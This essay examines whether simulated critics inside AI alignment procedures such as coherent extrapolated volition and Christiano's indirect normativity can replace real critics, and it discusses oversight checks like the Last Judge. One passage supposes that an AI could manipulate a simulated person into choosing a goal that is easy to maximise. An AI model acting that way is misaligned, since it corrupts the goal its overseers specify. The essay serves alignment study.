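# Whether simulated deliberation inside an idealization procedure can replace real critics

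## What an idealization procedure is and what a critic does for it

An idealization procedure bases decisions on what people would want under improved conditions, such as more knowledge or longer debate. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. His friend knows that it is in box B. Handing over box A would honour the request but leave Fred disappointed, so the friend considers what Fred would ask for if he knew where the diamond was, and gives him box B.

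Knowledge is only one of the proposed improvements. *On the limits of idealized values* (Joe Carlsmith, 2021) discusses the theory that a person's idealized attitudes determine what is valuable for that person. Its list of possible improvements also includes vivid acquaintance with the facts, freedom from bias, greater intelligence and empathy, and reaching the end point of argument or bargaining among representatives of different perspectives. If a procedure includes bargaining, somebody has to choose the participants.

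Fred's case is unusually easy. He has a settled aim and one false belief about how to reach it, and anyone can check the answer by opening box B. Carlsmith thinks few of the cases that make idealization attractive are this easy. In his harder example, a novel contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose an altruist learns that it would make her an egoist too. The values the procedure yields depend on whether it has her read the book, and on the theory under discussion there is no independent truth about value to compare the results against, so whoever designs the procedure has to decide whether she reads it.

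Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), would apply this kind of reasoning to all of humanity. A very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, and would act where those wishes agree. The procedure's extrapolation base is the set of people whose minds it starts from, which for CEV is everyone now alive.

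Even that apparently natural base needs defending. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives several reasons for leaving out the dead and any intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, including that the living could decide to include them later and that the excluded are not around to protest. Small children and uncontacted tribes cannot protest effectively either, but the article includes them because they will live in the future that results and because ignoring powerless living people seems shabbier. The case for the base therefore rests partly on decency and partly on a forecast of who could protest effectively, so real people influence the procedure before it simulates anyone.

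Yudkowsky grants that the programmers choose the starting point, even if the extrapolated population later rewrites the procedure. If a few designers choose the base and the method, the outsiders who would have caught their mistakes may appear only as simulations, and those simulations run on the method that may contain the mistake.

### What a critic can contribute

A critic can bring an objection nobody had raised, information the designers lack, errors that differ from theirs, persistence after a first dismissal, and the power to refuse, publicise or block. This list helps to organise some very different cases, but nobody has shown that it is complete, and its items overlap.

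The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic reason for wanting new objections from somebody else. In a 1987 essay on war games, which the blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes at length, he offered an impossibility theorem that a person, however rigorous his analysis, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Schelling concluded that games could produce insights that solitary analysis could not. But his players often took the part of someone absent, such as a Russian leader. The theorem shows why a planner needs something outside his own list, but not that he needs the actual Russian leader.

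CEV's own literature includes an objection of this kind from a real person. In one scheme for combining extrapolated wishes, credited on Arbital to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, delegates bargain with one another, and if the talks fail, each has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this fallback gives bargaining power to people who want to harm others. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want a hell for everyone else, and that the other 99 per cent would each build a heaven for all. If the majority values the heaven at 1, nothing at 0 and the hell at −100, letting the talks fail is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. That is slightly worse than nothing, so the 1 per cent can demand the whole future in return for sparing everyone the hell. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the point and wrote that anyone who could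 not reliably see it, possibly himself included, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

A critic may also contribute information without having a clever argument to make. Some of that knowledge is hard to put into a list of facts. Carlsmith describes Denny, who knows that a $10,000 donation to a malaria charity would save several lives in expectation but is still inclined to buy a grand piano. If Denny pictured those lives more vividly, or saw the effect of the money, he would want to donate. Someone who has nursed a child through malaria knows what the statistic stands for. Similarly, people who have lived a religious vocation or a life on the land know what it is like from the inside. A procedure could try to reconstruct such knowledge, but its designers might have trouble telling a good reconstruction from a merely plausible one.

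A critic can also be useful even if she is wrong as often as the designers are, as long as her mistakes differ from theirs. When judges' errors are correlated, consulting more of those judges does not reveal the errors. Ten people who add up the same miscopied column of figures will agree on the wrong total. An eleventh who copied the column separately may make her own mistake, but her total will differ from theirs and prompt everyone to check the original.

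Persistence matters because it is easy to dismiss an objection once. A real critic who gets a bad answer can come back with a better example, or with friends, and she decides when to stop. A simulated critic comes back only if the procedure runs it again, and the procedure can also change what the critic cares about. Arbital describes a safeguard that uses the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to accept or reject the result extrapolated from everyone. If any simulated person worries about this check, the designers are to delete the worry and extrapolate the person without it. They would do this for a technical reason, to keep the check from influencing the result it checks, but no one can do it to a critic outside the procedure.

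A minority that cannot persuade the majority can still protect itself through its capacity to resist. The online essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out that in ordinary politics nobody can suddenly start oppressing a 49 per cent minority without loss or risk. A narrow majority that barely cares about the persecution will not vote for it if it would mean civil war. An AI that acts for the majority and is certain to prevail would remove that check. The essay suggests that designers could restore part of it by having extrapolated delegates negotiate without any certainty of victory. They could, but the minority would then have its bargaining position only because the designers granted it.

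Uptake, a term from the philosopher of science Helen Longino, means here that once someone has raised an objection, those in charge weigh it and it can change the result. Rolin (2021) lists uptake among Longino's four norms for scientific communities, along with publicly recognized venues for criticism, shared standards and a tempered equality of intellectual authority. Longino also holds that effective criticism needs a diversity of perspectives, which is separate from uptake because it concerns who raises the objections.

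An exchange beneath the Arbital article shows how hard uptake can be to judge. A reader objected that giving equal weight to everyone alive is one of many possible choices. One could instead weight people by their present influence, or include everyone who has ever lived or the people who would have existed in future generations. Equal weighting would also sharply reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the proposal is meant to secure. The reply pointed to two newly added sections but expressed doubt that they would satisfy the reader. The objection therefore led to new text but no change in the base, and it is difficult for an outsider to tell whether it ever could have changed the base.

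### Three kinds of simulated critic

A simulated critic is a model that produces objections on someone else's behalf, whether it runs inside the procedure or inside a person's head. These models differ a good deal in where their objections come from.

Designers write or choose a scripted critic's objections. Arbital's scripted critic is Alice, an invented outsider who demands that the procedure include her even if the extrapolated Alice, given the power, would act against everyone else. Her demand is there to introduce the answer. This is a good way to explain a position but a weak test of it, because the person who wrote the challenge also knew the reply.

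Other critics are unscripted but still come from the designers' own minds. A designer may sincerely ask what an opponent would say, without deciding the answer in advance, as Yudkowsky does when he imagines what advice terrorist programmers would give him. A procedure might instead extrapolate the designer and have the improved version criticise the original. Philosophers of science disagree about how far such self-criticism can go. Justin Biddle argues that Longino's account presupposes individuals who are completely open to any criticism, and that it is not really social because such individuals could in principle criticise their beliefs on their own. Eigi (2015), in *On the social nature of objectivity*, replies that even completely open individuals need a community for the kind of criticism that maintains objectivity. If Biddle is right about such individuals, a sufficiently open-minded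 designer could do without other critics. Actual designers are less open than that, so they can rely on his argument only to a limited extent.

A critic modelled on a person draws on data about an actual individual or group, and its designers need not foresee its objections. CEV is meant to use critics of this kind, since it would in principle start from a detailed model of each mind.

Models can produce results their designers did not anticipate, so it is wrong to dismiss all simulated criticism, as people sometimes do, on the ground that designers can only simulate what they anticipate. That objection is close to true of scripted critics, but Schelling provided a counterexample to it as a claim about models in general. According to an LSE blog, in 1969 he scattered zinc and copper coins at random over a chequerboard. He took the coins in turn, leaving each in place if at least half of the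 coins next to it were of the same metal and otherwise moving it to the nearest square that met this condition, and then repeated the process. No rule requires the coins to form separate districts. Yet Hayes (2013) explains that, with households in place of coins, a mixed population can segregate even though no one in it desires that outcome, which a person could fail to foresee despite knowing every rule.

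In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) explained why this happens while answering Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything. He wrote that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect of them. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that all the consequences of a fact come to mind along with the fact. This assumption is false, so merely working out the consequences has some value.

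The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* notes that Turing had changed the subject, since Lovelace wrote about originating something and he replied about surprising someone. Lovelace was long dead and could not correct his version of her argument. Both points matter for simulated critics. Schelling's board can reveal an unexpected consequence of preferences about neighbours, but it cannot reveal that a landlord turned a family away, because it has no landlords. Similarly, a critic modelled on a stranger may well surprise its designers with what follows from their data about her. Something else has to fill the gaps in that data, and the designers' own assumptions are an obvious candidate.

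### Finding errors and owing a hearing

The points above concern whether simulation finds the errors that real critics would find. Even if it does, designers may still owe people a hearing. A judge who could predict a defendant's testimony word for word might reach the correct verdict without calling him, but he could still complain that she never heard him. A court can also give a defendant a full and respectful hearing and learn nothing from it.

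Some objections to designing an AI around one's own values are like the defendant's. John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, distinguishes the principled complaint that doing so would be uncooperative, undemocratic and coercive from the practical worry that, if many people tried it, it would cause a race to the bottom. The principled complaint applies even if the values are good. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter will give it no independent weight, so for them the only question is how good the simulation is.

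In practice the two questions are harder to keep apart than the courtroom example suggests, because a person's protest is also evidence. Yudkowsky holds that between human beings, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. Although this sounds like a right, Yudkowsky supports it with two reasons to expect error: people are too unreliable at working out what others would want, and too inclined to meddle in their lives "for their own good". He adds that different precautions apply to a genie, his stand-in for a very powerful AI. The better the extrapolation, the less those reasons support Fred's veto, and if it were perfect, Fred would have to argue that he is owed a hearing for its own sake.

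## Coherent extrapolated volition and its simulated society

Yudkowsky announced the proposal in the Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004). He joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, the expected arrival of superhuman intelligence, he would assume that the entire human species was happy with it. Several people objected, and he answered some of them in a list of questions at the end of the text. The main text also contains opponents he invented, so readers can compare what the real and invented critics contributed.

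### Growing up farther together

One of CEV's conditions is that people "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky explains that the model should not extrapolate the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell". People change through contact with one another, so a forecast that left the contact out would be a poor one. He also hopes that social life makes people nicer, and he wants the extrapolation to capture that. (Paul Christiano's later proposal has one person deliberate in isolation with unlimited computing.)

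Criticism would therefore be a normal part of what happens inside the model. If a vegetarian would think differently after living next door to a dairy farmer for ten years, the procedure is supposed to capture that, along with whatever the farmer would learn from her. Yudkowsky admits that probably nobody can predict social interaction in the real world, though he thinks individuals are just as hard to predict. He therefore asks only for the predictable features of the outcome. Where the possible outcomes vary a lot, which he calls spread, the AI should leave the options open.

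CEV's simulated society might leave out parts of social life. Yudkowsky writes that CEV "may judge some memetic dynamics as not worth extrapolating", meaning some of the ways ideas spread between people. His example is a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show, which few people would mind leaving out. But satirists, street preachers and strikers also get attention by being hard to ignore, and some of them have no politer way to get it. A filter based on how a message spreads, regardless of whether it is true, could exclude them too. Yudkowsky does not say how the filter would distinguish them from the television show.

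People's own ideals would also exclude some of their desires from their volition. In one example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts other people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition because Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less.

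Suppose Fred is furious because his foreman cheats the workers of their wages, but he would like to be a calmer man. The calmer Fred would still know about the cheating, but he might no longer bother to complain. People whose objections depend on a motive they dislike in themselves could disappear in this way even if the designers act in good faith, because, like Fred, they supply the standard themselves.

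### The anticipation objection

The anticipation objection, that a simulated society can raise only what its designers thought of, works no better against CEV than against Schelling's coins. The designers of CEV supply a method for extrapolating minds, and the people in the model come up with the arguments. When Christian Rovner asked how extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky said that the model of each mind should approximate the ideal of inserting new knowledge into the mind, having the person think for a year, and seeing what their opinions would be after fifty years of growing up.

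In arguing against rival schemes, Yudkowsky supposes that human motivation is a sum of 245 drives, U₁(x) to U₂₄₅(x). A designer who programs in ten moral principles supplies at best rough copies, V₁(x) to V₁₀(x), of the first ten. The copies will be wrong in places, and the AI will ignore U₁₁(x) to U₂₄₅(x), so people will protest whenever it violates one of those. A procedure that starts from actual minds includes the drives its designers forgot to list. Yudkowsky says that human psychology does not really run on utility functions, but the argument does not depend on that assumption.

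The output of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) can also change the procedure itself. Yudkowsky calls CEV an initial dynamic, meaning a starting procedure for working out what people would want in its place. The answer could be another AI, a constitution or an orderly shutdown. In a mailing-list exchange, Michael Roy Ames said it was confusing to talk about collective volition doing anything, since he took it to be data about what people want. In his reply, *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing* (2004), Yudkowsky conceded that the wording was confusing but kept the claim. The AI is supposed to work out what extrapolated humankind would decide, and humankind might decide to change the AI's code.

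Arbital adds that people who disagree about the answer might still accept the method in advance. For example, two scientists might have figures for the mass of the electron that differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and both would reject a compromise, but they could agree on an AI that reasons from evidence and prefers simple explanations. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to CEV, because a measurement can show that one of the scientists was wrong. On the theory of value that Carlsmith discusses, no independent fact can show that a result of extrapolation is wrong.

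The objection fails, then, if it means that designers must foresee every argument. But their choices, such as whom to model and how closely, still affect which unforeseen arguments have any influence. CEV includes everyone alive, but that does not guarantee that everyone's objection is in the model. Yudkowsky told Rovner that most individual details might only add to the spread, or might not cohere enough with the rest of humanity to matter. Elsewhere he suggests that very rough models based on very little information might correctly predict some aspects of the result. That is plausible for emergencies, since predicting that a particular fisherman would rather not be killed does not require a detailed model of him. But an objection that occurs to one person in a million is the sort of detail a rough model leaves out. She might persuade the others if she had the chance. To find out, the procedure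 would have to simulate her arguing with them, which is the work the rough model was meant to avoid.

Designers must also say what it means to know more or to be wiser. Samantha Atkins, another correspondent, suggested that a rare individual might have a better vision than the collective, perhaps one that most people would share once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky asked how the procedure could recognise wisdom except through people's own judgment of it. It can start with the definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, then work out what definition those wiser people would choose, and so on, but it cannot start with the final definition. He strongly dislikes giving wise and kind people more weight, and says that programmers who picked the leaders by their own criteria would be taking over the world by proxy.

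This means the designers don't have to define "wiser", but they still have to define "knew more" and "thought faster", which the first step relies on. Arbital later acknowledges that even "know more" seems complicated and value-laden. Repeating the process may not undo a bad definition. Yudkowsky accepts that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. He is content with any of them as long as people end up somewhere nice to live.

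The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was more concerned about this in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (2005). If minds settle into one of a few end states as they learn more, and the same person could reach different ones depending on their surroundings, CEV might pick the state that most people reach on average across all plausible surroundings. Goertzel was not comfortable with deciding the future that way. Surroundings include other people, so the result would depend on which opponents each simulated person met, and perhaps in what order. A designer could influence the result through these choices without writing any of the arguments.

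Finally, the procedure needs a test for whether an objection has succeeded. In the 2004 text, a wish gains weight as more people share it, feel it more strongly or hold it as part of a more settled philosophy. Opposition loses weight if it is muddled, Yudkowsky's word for self-contradictory. Ten per cent of humanity with a strong, clear preference might outweigh 60 per cent with a weak, muddled one. This favours minorities with intense preferences, especially articulate ones. Someone who would resent both being given a thing and being denied it counts as muddled, though she may only be reacting to two bad options.

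In a companion article on the Alignment Forum about extrapolated volition as a moral theory, the idealized person considers more arguments only as long as they do not hack his brain. This condition is sensible, but someone has to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. If one simulated critic changed a hundred million minds in an afternoon, she might have manipulated them or found a devastating objection.

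### Terrorists, Dennis and Christian Rovner

People occasionally asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He first answers that it would cover the solar system in tiny copies of the Qur'an, much as another careless team's AI might cover it in smiley faces. Then he imagines terrorists who keep al-Qaeda's morals and would still reduce Israel and the United States to ash, but who are brilliant, cautious and afraid of ruining the future of Islam through their own mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence, and resolve to follow it themselves. One proposes telling him to implement the Qur'an. Another replies that he would never take that advice, and that they need rules strong enough to rescue someone from errors he does not know he is making.

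Yudkowsky thinks such people would advise him to extrapolate an improved version of himself and, since they could not get him to include only Islam, to include the whole world.

A designer can usefully check a rule by imagining an enemy following it, because if the prospect alarms him, he has learned something about the rule. Yudkowsky would sternly tell terrorists designing CEV not to check that humanity had chosen Islam, so he will not write his own favourite rights into it.

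The passage is much weaker evidence of what real opponents would accept. Yudkowsky made these terrorists cautious and afraid of error before they said anything. A real member of al-Qaeda might refuse the exercise at the start, because he denies that his religion is one candidate among several. The programmer who suggests the Qur'an comes close to this position, and his colleague answers by pointing to the purpose of the thought experiment.

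The imagined terrorists raise a difficulty for CEV. Because only about a quarter of the world is Islamic, they want Yudkowsky to extrapolate further, until everyone shares their faith. Anyone sure of being right has the same reason to ask for more extrapolation. Yudkowsky agrees to extrapolate to a medium distance, meaning as far as wishes that people would accept after long education and argument, and leaves anything beyond that for the extrapolated people to settle.

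Dennis, another invented character, thinks it would be fair for him to own the world, and he calls CEV unfair because it does not give it to him. Yudkowsky tells readers who bring Dennis up that he will delete their names from any advice before he looks at it, so they cannot advise him to give the world to them instead. Their best general advice is then to ignore people like Dennis. He also complains that he has "not yet heard the objectors protest in their own right". If they offered an alternative they wanted themselves, they would have to defend it. Objecting on someone else's behalf is easy, but so is agreeing on someone else's behalf, and the terrorists' advice to include all the world is agreement of that kind.

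Rovner himself protested that two of Yudkowsky's passages made him very uncomfortable, though he could not say why. In one, Yudkowsky imagines discovering that he belongs to the 5 per cent of people whose philosophies work out to pure libertarianism, and that he has thrown away the only chance to free humanity. His response is "the hell with it", since that would still be better than being dead. In the other, he calls it a real possibility that 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the remaining 20 per cent, or to make sure that they grow into selfish bastards too.

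Yudkowsky thought that Rovner believed in inalienable rights and disliked seeing CEV put them to a vote. But an AI can learn about such a right only from the people who perceive it, and if most extrapolated people do not, the right may lose the vote. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's perception of a right to have power over him. Rovner replied, "Not over me, but over themselves."

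This demand is more modest than the one in the question, since it requires only that the majority leave the minority alone. Yudkowsky answered that it would build an individualist arrangement into the starting procedure, a step he thinks is irreversible. He argues that a collective procedure can decide to give everyone control over their own life, but separate individual volitions have no way to rewrite the rules between them, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. But disenfranchisement can be irreversible too. If the 80 per cent exclude the others, the others have no vote in the next round, and only those who remain can correct mistakes.

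Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a starting procedure that allows coercion, even given the argument about irreversibility. He agreed that CEV could in theory do arbitrarily awful things if it failed to find the good in people. He guessed that CEV's successor would have a bill of rights, and that for each right in it the majority would later say he should never have left it to a vote. But he did not change the procedure, saying that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He referred Rovner to a final check by an outsider, the Last Judge, or to whatever verification the theory turned out to require. Rovner thought he understood by the end, but said that it "still feels uncomfortable".

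The 80 per cent scenario was in Yudkowsky's own text, but Rovner kept asking questions until Yudkowsky had spelled out what it would mean for CEV to be wrong. He also asked for the missing steps in an inference Yudkowsky had treated as obvious. The terrorists never press Yudkowsky like this. While questioning him, Rovner also worked out that he himself was a libertarian, which he had not known how to say when he started.

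Yudkowsky controlled the venue as well as the replies. He announced that members of his mailing list could argue about what CEV would produce only if they donated to his institute, at rates from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. He wanted to discourage idle speculation, and anyone could still point out a problem for free. But Rovner's problem began with a speculation about what CEV might produce, so whether it could be raised for free depended on how generously Yudkowsky interpreted that exemption.

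Thomas Cederborg, who found the flaw in the bargaining scheme, has since made a demand close to Rovner's. In the discussion of his *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he argues that an ordinary person with no special influence over an AI project should reject any powerful AI that takes its preferences about him from billions of other people and gives him no meaningful say in which ones it adopts. Without that say, the person has no particular reason to expect the AI to help him rather than hurt him. Cederborg does not regard the say as special treatment, because everyone could have it at once, and he calls it necessary but far from sufficient. Yudkowsky's answer to Rovner would apply here too, since a rule guaranteeing each person a say settles a moral question before anyone's extrapolated self has considered it. But leaving the rule out also exposes people to a danger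 they never agreed to.

### The fidelity dilemma

Correspondents often asked Yudkowsky what would happen if an AI could model people only by simulating them in such detail that the simulations became people. This possibility is a problem for anyone who wants good simulated critics, because the more closely a model resembles a real critic, the more likely it is to raise her objection as she would. But if the model is itself a person, the designers have created someone in order to consult her, and they can alter her or switch her off. The simulated person would then be owed a hearing of her own, including about what the designers were doing to her.

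Yudkowsky hopes to avoid creating sentient simulations of people. He points out that he can imagine people, at least approximately, without creating them. He says perfect prediction is impossible anyway, because quantum events will make a person and their model diverge. Designers could require that no simulation be sentient, but he accepts that this might limit how accurately the AI could predict individuals.

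He thinks that predictions about humanity as a whole might still be reliable. An approximate extrapolation might give 99 per cent confidence that a perfect one would show between 78 and 82 per cent of people agreeing on something. Pollsters do something similar when they predict an election without knowing how a particular person will vote. But the figure leaves out the minority's reasons. If someone in the minority has an argument that would win over half the majority, the figure is wrong, and a model too coarse to produce her argument will not reveal the mistake. A poll has less of this problem because it measures what people think now, not what they would think after hearing everyone out.

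Yudkowsky also worries that a ban on sentient simulations could introduce systematic bias or stop the extrapolation from getting started. It might also keep the extrapolation from addressing particular moral questions, such as what counts as a sentient simulation. The designers would need to answer that question before building the model, so they could not leave it to the model. Yudkowsky wrote, "Ask me again about this problem in a year," and left it unresolved.

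### Saying no to the result

"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) gives warnings more weight than recommendations. Yudkowsky writes that the starting procedure should be cautious about approving actions and should "listen carefully for 'no'". In his example, there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could follow. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. A simulated critic who wants to prevent something would therefore need less support than one who wants to bring something about.

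Two days later he had second thoughts, which he left in the text. Rules that let a minority block the majority also make it hard to correct mistakes in the programmers' first attempt, so a sufficiently strong majority might need the power to rewrite the procedure outright. He therefore demoted these rules to possible features of a good future society, to be kept in the starting procedure only if they did not cause too much inertia.

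Philip Sutton asked what would happen if a living person disagreed with the CEV. Yudkowsky replied that complete silence might be an appropriate response. He thought arguing with your own extrapolated volition was silly and also harmful, because you would be rationalising against a good answer you would otherwise have reached. But he did not think anyone had to defer to it, because the extrapolation might be wrong and had no moral authority. He would go on making his own decisions "so that someday I can grow up and vote". He expected direct voting to take over once people were wise enough that their votes matched their volitions.

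In the meantime, a living critic's distress would have some effect, since Yudkowsky promises that "if we scream, the rules change". He also thinks the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning, because they might start asking their volitions for answers and stop inventing their own philosophies. That fear is reasonable, but if the AI hid its reasoning, the critic could not find out whether the simulated version of her had raised her objection, or what answer it had received.

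Two early critics wanted living people to have more contact with the procedure. Bill Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) called for ongoing interaction between humanity and the AI instead of a "final" volition computed in advance. The word "final" was unfair, since Yudkowsky had presented CEV as a starting procedure, but his reply to Sutton leaves little room for interaction before people are ready to vote. Goertzel proposed that living people study the output of a first extrapolator, that a second extrapolator then start from the people they had become, and so on. Once successive results substantially agreed for a few rounds, people could place some trust in them.

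Goertzel offered this mainly for amusement, but it would bring real critics back between rounds. They could spot an omission, and the next extrapolation would start from people who knew about it. However, the results might also persuade them. If the second extrapolation agreed with the first, that could be because the first was accurate or because everybody had read it.

Yudkowsky's own outside check is the Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person chosen by the programmers to look at the predicted outcome and answer only "proceed" or "stop". He was not sure that the finished theory would require a judge, and he worried about giving the past a veto over the future. An American of 1800 who opposed slavery, Yudkowsky's example of a harm that once seemed normal, might still be horrified to see interracial marriage in the year 2000. Something in a much better future is bound to horrify people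 today too, so the judge would have to distinguish a moral catastrophe from culture shock.

Restricting the judge to a single-bit verdict limits the judge's power. Yudkowsky forbids the programmers to steer a running CEV but allows them to switch it off, or to delegate that decision. If the outcome is unacceptable, they may try another definition. He would allow about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since a choice among three options carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Sixteen attempts would carry 4 bits, and he thinks programmers who made that many would be looking for a result they liked.

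The Last Judge is a real critic who can block the outcome, which Rovner could not do, but a yes-or-no verdict cannot convey a reason. Suppose the outcome is excellent except that the model is wrong about deaf people and would lead to all of them being cured against their will. The judge must either accept this or reject the whole outcome. Goertzel said he would not accept the result merely because a Last Judge had approved it, since he feared that things were "subtler than yea-or-nay".

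### What the later version changes

Arbital presents CEV as a target for a project's second very advanced AI, after an earlier and more limited one has dealt with the immediate danger. It briefly defines CEV as what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. This definition drops the earlier condition that people had grown up farther together. CEV would still combine people's wishes, possibly through bargaining delegates, but bargaining over fixed aims does not replace years of living among people who might change those aims.

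A single human judge remains an option, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the judge answers 0, so that nothing but the verdict gets out. The article illustrates the dilemma with ancient Greeks who build a CEV. If they look at the result, they may reject it because it contains too few glorious deaths in combat. If they refuse on principle to look, a fault in the program may turn their world into paperclips. According to the article, repeated attempts are also dangerous, because the version that finally passes will probably be the first one whose remaining flaws are all hidden.

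Arbital describes a check that replaces the living judge with simulated ones, the extrapolated versions of the project's contributors. It is meant for the case where 90 per cent of extrapolated humanity would happily let people create artificial persons and hurt them. The simulated contributors would vote on the result of extrapolating humanity, and the AI would weight their votes by the size of their contributions. If they voted no, the AI would extrapolate humanity again, leaving out every decision process that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. If they rejected that result too, the AI would shut down.

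In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers did not deserve a larger vote than anyone else, although he let them refuse to continue. Here the contributors' extrapolated selves have that power to refuse. They might get past culture shock where the living contributors could not, as an extrapolated Greek might learn to do without glorious deaths. But the same method produces both the result and its judges. If it wrongly makes everyone more tolerant of cruelty, the judges will be too, whereas a living person has at least not been through the faulty process.

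Arbital acknowledges that two of its arguments against including other mammals apply equally well to the rest of humanity, and so would support extrapolating only the programmers. The first is that if it is right to include someone, the programmers' extrapolated selves will work that out and do it. The second is that one can care about someone's welfare without giving their extrapolated wishes a vote, since those wishes might contain something horrible. Arbital's main reason for still including the rest of humanity is again that people, unlike other mammals, can support the project or object to an unfair takeover.

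Arbital gives no argument that programmers who extrapolated only themselves would miss something. Yudkowsky's 2004 argument about forgotten drives does not show this either, because programmers are human and presumably have most of the 245 drives themselves. They do lack other people's experience. If they extrapolated only themselves, what a nurse in a malaria ward knows could enter the extrapolation only as part of "knew more", and their definition of that phrase would determine how much of it did.

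## Christiano's proposal for one person deliberating in isolation

The smallest possible extrapolation base is a single person, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano formalized that case in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Indirect normativity, a term he took from Bostrom, means giving an AI a method for working out what to value instead of a list of values. CEV is another example. Christiano did not think his version adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise specification of a goal that an AI could pursue unrestricted without obviously causing something terrible.

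### How the construction works

The construction begins with a mathematical definition of a person. The designers put her in a box, record what she perceives and how she responds, and define her model as the simplest one that fits the record. They then specify a simulated setting in which the model can reflect for centuries with the help of an enormously powerful computer. At the end, the model returns U, which becomes the AI's goal. In *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post that summarises the proposal, U is a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano considers organising an AI around maximising the expected value of such a function.

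Nobody has to run the simulation. The person's centuries of thought exist only in a definition, so they take no computing time. Yudkowsky has explained the appeal of such definitions with chess. Telling a program to make "good moves" is useless, but a programmer who can say exactly which positions count as wins can define perfect play and then start approximating it, even though no computer could search far enough to find it. Christiano's AI would similarly estimate what the person would conclude.

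The required form of the answer limits what the person can object to. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that the proposal assumes consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, and suggests that designers choose this view because it is the easiest to teach a computer. After long reflection, the person might decide that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, but she would still have to express that conclusion as a way of scoring outcomes.

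Isolation is partly a safeguard. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a 2012 discussion of the proposal, one participant noted that the process might return a number for the AI to try to control, rather than describe a goal. Another worried that the AI could then get the hypothetical person to choose something easy to maximise. It could not send her a message, but if she simulated it to see what it would do, it could act in a way meant to influence her. The reply was that the AI has no such influence if she does not listen to it. That seems right, but a person isolated in this way would not hear from anyone else outside the process either.

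The person could choose to deliberate with simulated people. Carlsmith imagines a ghostly version of himself, outside the world, that can copy itself, bring in any actual or possible human, and build a parliament or a whole civilization before reporting what it values. Christiano commented that his 2012 write-up contained something a bit like this. CEV's modelled society starts with everyone alive, whereas here the first person would decide whether to simulate anyone else and what to do with their objections.

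Christiano also proposes in his comment a way to keep reflection from going wrong. He would take small steps, each approved by the people the previous step produced, and begin with obvious problems such as the risk of extinction and destructive conflict. After those steps, people could probably choose the next improvement better than we can. But he thinks even the simple steps involve value judgments. A person has conflicting desires, and an early step can strengthen some of them over others, much as an early reform can change the balance of power in a country. If the first step makes an ambivalent person calmer, her calmer side will have more influence on whether she approves the second.

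### Which objections an isolated person could find

More computing helps most with objections that follow from what the person already knows. Carlsmith gives the example of Giovanni, who believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit when the money could save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. Giovanni can see that these beliefs conflict by comparing them, without learning any new facts, and centuries of reflection would give him plenty of chances to do so. Cederborg's objection to the bargaining scheme was also of this kind, since it followed from the scheme's rules and a line of arithmetic.

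A large enough computer could even print every possible page of text, including every objection that fits on a page and the denial of each one. The person can check any step of logic an objection depends on. But if an objection is that the villagers near a proposed quarry regard the hill as sacred, she may have no way to find out whether they do.

What she can recover depends on her memories and on whatever library the designers give her. She could simulate every world that fits this information and look for the villagers there. But if she has never heard of the village, worlds in which its people revere the hill fit her memories just as well as worlds in which they would happily sell it. More computing would let her describe both kinds of world in greater detail without telling her which is real. (If the villagers in those worlds were detailed enough to be people, she would also face the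 fidelity dilemma.)

She could partly get around this by leaving the question open in her answer. U could give a high score to outcomes in which the AI asks the villagers about the hill and does as they wish. Missing facts are then mainly a danger when she does not realise she needs them, which is Schelling's problem again. She could try to guard against that too by having the AI ask everyone about everything, but then the real villagers' answers would mostly determine the outcome, and the centuries of isolated reflection would matter much less.

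She might also think of the right objection and reject it. Suppose she imagines a villager who says no payment could make up for losing the hill. She understands the sentence, but no place has ever mattered to her that way, so she decides he has an ordinary attachment that he would get over. If she returns to the question a century later, she may dismiss him again with more confidence.

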